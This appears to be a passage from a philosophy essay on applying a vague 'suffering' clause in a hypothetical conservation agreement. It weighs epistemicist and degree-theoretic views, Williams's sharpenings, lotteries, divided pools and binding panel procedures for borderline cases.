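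Other theories give the arbiter less freedom. Epistemicists such as Timothy Williamson think that borderline cases have answers we can't know. On their view, the arbiter faces ordinary uncertainty and should weigh the possible answers by how likely and how important they are. People who think that truth comes in degrees can tell her to do whatever is permissible to the highest degree, which would favor protecting the buds, by 55 to 45. Isaac Levi's rule for uncertainty is, roughly, to choose the acceptable option with the best worst outcome. This would also favor protecting the buds if harming a creature that suffers is worse than wrongly losing the company a harvest. Susanna Rinard's theory gives the arbiter no guidance, because it implies that what she should do is itself indeterminate.

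I find Williams's view more plausible for the buds than for the mats. The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield has an example that supports it, in which you have to choose between giving to an arts charity and a homeless charity. If the two were exactly tied, an extra penny for one of them would settle the matter, but it doesn't. *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values* treats such conflicts as cases of indeterminacy. The arbiter's choice about the buds seems similar, since one more reflection in their favor would hardly turn a free choice into a compulsory one. But on Williams's account she may also let the company harvest the mats, because three of the 100 reflections support it. Under Randomize, she is unlikely to allow this, but it wouldn't be wrong if she did. Most people would think she had ignored the agreement, and theories that use degrees of truth can explain why.

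### Drawing lots and dividing the pools

The trustees could draw lots instead of choosing, with 55 balls in an urn for protecting the buds and 45 for collecting them. Or they could divide what is at stake. If the reserve has 100 similar pools, they could open 45 to bud collectors and 3 to mat harvesters. Either way, each side's share matches its support among the reflections.

Suppose we score a ruling on the buds by the share of pools for which it is correct, or by the expected share if the ruling depends on a draw.

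| Ruling | If the buds suffer | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Protect every pool | 1 | 0 |
| Open every pool | 0 | 1 |
| Draw lots, 55 to 45 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Open 45 of the 100 pools | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Whether or not the buds suffer, one of the two outright rulings is better than both compromises. Dividing the pools also guarantees a mistake, because the parties don't conclude in any of the 100 reflections that buds suffer in some pools but not in others.

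Williams's account rules out both compromises, since it allows only options that are best on some sharpening. He shows this with a version of Alpha's case that adds a coin toss. If Alpha is Omega, investing is worth 100 and refusing is worth 10. If he isn't, investing is worth −100 and refusing is worth −90. Deciding by a fair coin toss, with a bonus of 1 for tossing, is worth 56 in the first case and −94 in the second. Investing is better in the first case and refusing is better in the second, so tossing is not best on either sharpening.

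It seems odd to tell Alpha to choose at random but not to toss a coin, when the odds are the same. Williams replies that someone who chooses makes up his mind, which guides his later choices, while someone who tosses a coin is trying to stay neutral. He finds the result puzzling but sees no argument that it is wrong.

The result is less persuasive when there are two sides. Alpha has only himself to satisfy, but the company and the mats' defenders both need to trust the outcome. They can watch someone draw a ball from an urn, whereas an arbiter who claims to have chosen at random may have taken a bribe. Drawing lots also loses little accuracy. If we treat the shares as ordinary probabilities, always protecting the buds would be right 55% of the time and drawing lots 50.5%. For the mats, the figures are 97% and about 94%. The trustees should make a single draw from the 100 reflections and use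 it for both questions, so that they can't protect the buds but not the mats.

Dividing the pools may also be a sensible settlement if each side could bear part of a loss more easily than all of it. But it would then be a bargain between living people, not an application of what Hesketh and Dacosta would have concluded.

### Counting the reflections differently

These results also depend on which reflections are admissible. Suppose the landowners read the chapter on behavior first in 50 of the 100 reflections and the chapter on nerves first in the other 50. When they start with behavior, they conclude in all 50 that the mats suffer and in 45 that the buds do. When they start with nerves, the figures are 47 and 10. A court might find evidence in Hesketh's letters for admitting only one of these orders.

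| Rule | Both orders (97% mats, 55% buds) | Behavior first (100%, 90%) | Nerves first (94%, 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | No verdict on either | Protect mats, no verdict on buds | No verdict on either |
| More likely than not | Protect both | Protect both | Protect mats only |
| At least 95% | Protect mats, no verdict on buds | Protect mats, no verdict on buds | No verdict on either |
| Pools opened for mats and buds | 3 and 45 | 0 and 10 | 6 and 80 |

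Where the result is "no verdict", a protective default would always decide for the creatures, and the opposite default would always decide for the company. Suppose instead that an arbiter could give only verdicts that at least one admissible reflection supports. If only the behavior-first reflections were admissible, the arbiter could no longer release the mats.

The percentages can change even if nobody excludes a reflection. Suppose someone divides each nerves-first reflection into three, according to whether the landowners talk in the morning, afternoon or evening, and the time of day never affects their conclusion. There are now 200 reflections, and 150 of them start with nerves. The share in which the landowners protect the mats falls only to 95.5%, but the share in which they protect the buds falls from 55% to 37.5%. The company now has a majority on the buds only because someone described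 half of the original reflections in more detail.

This trick doesn't work on a unanimity rule, but any rule that uses percentages needs a way to weight the reflections. Williams notes that if there are infinitely many sharpenings, we can't find their shares by counting, and need a measure that assigns a weight to each set of them. Hesketh could have paused over a page for any length of time, so there are presumably infinitely many ways she could have reflected, and the agreement doesn't specify how the trustees should weight them.

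### Carrying out a procedure

Drafters can avoid counting possible reflections by specifying a procedure that somebody will actually carry out and making its result binding. For example, Hesketh and Dacosta could have required the trustees to choose seven islanders by lot whenever a new creature appeared. The seven would read a dossier in a fixed order, and the landowners' written reasons for their verdicts on familiar animals. After ninety days they would vote on whether the creature suffers.

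If the panel's conclusions were as variable as the landowners' in the example, it would have a 97% chance of protecting the mats and a 55% chance of protecting the buds. But its vote would give the trustees a determinate answer, recorded in the minutes. The drafters would still have to provide for a panelist who dies, a dossier nobody can agree on, and a losing side that demands a second panel. They would also have to expect both sides to lobby the panelists.

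The main objection is that this gets a determinate answer by stipulation. A clause that defined suffering by a coin toss would be just as determinate. If the panel voted that an injured calf doesn't suffer, the landowners would surely have said that the panel was wrong, which suggests that a vote couldn't change what they meant by the word. The panelists would also bring their own values, even if they tried to apply the landowners' reasons, much as a surrogate does under the mixed judgment standard. The drafters wanted a reflection clause partly to keep later people's values out.

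The reply is that the parties actually agreed to a procedure. Suppose Hesketh sells Dacosta a field for whatever price a named surveyor sets. Another surveyor might have set a different price, but neither party can complain that this isn't the price they would have negotiated, because they agreed to accept it. Williams points out that people can bring the vagueness of almost any word into their duties by making a promise, as when a contractor promises to install a water pipe safely. They can also reduce the vagueness by promising to accept the result of a procedure.

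This reply shows that the panel's verdict would bind the parties and their successors, but not that the verdict is what the parties meant, just as the surveyor's price may not be what the field is worth. How much this matters depends on the creature. If what the parties meant by "suffering" doesn't settle whether the word applies to the buds, the panel can't get their meaning wrong. But a panel that released the mats would go against 97 of the 100 reflections, and one that released the calf would contradict something the landowners clearly believed.

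Drafters can list the clear cases in the agreement and also guard against freak results by appointing three separate panels and following the majority. Using several panels helps most where the reflections already largely agree. If the panels were independent, following the majority would raise the chance of protecting the mats from 97% to about 99.7%, but the chance of protecting the buds only from 55% to about 57%.

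The reply works only if the parties agreed to the procedure. Hesketh and Dacosta's agreement doesn't mention a panel, and the trustees can't add one now and claim that the landowners consented to it. The trustees could sign a new agreement with the company to accept a panel's verdict, but that agreement would bind them because they had signed it, regardless of what Hesketh and Dacosta would have concluded.
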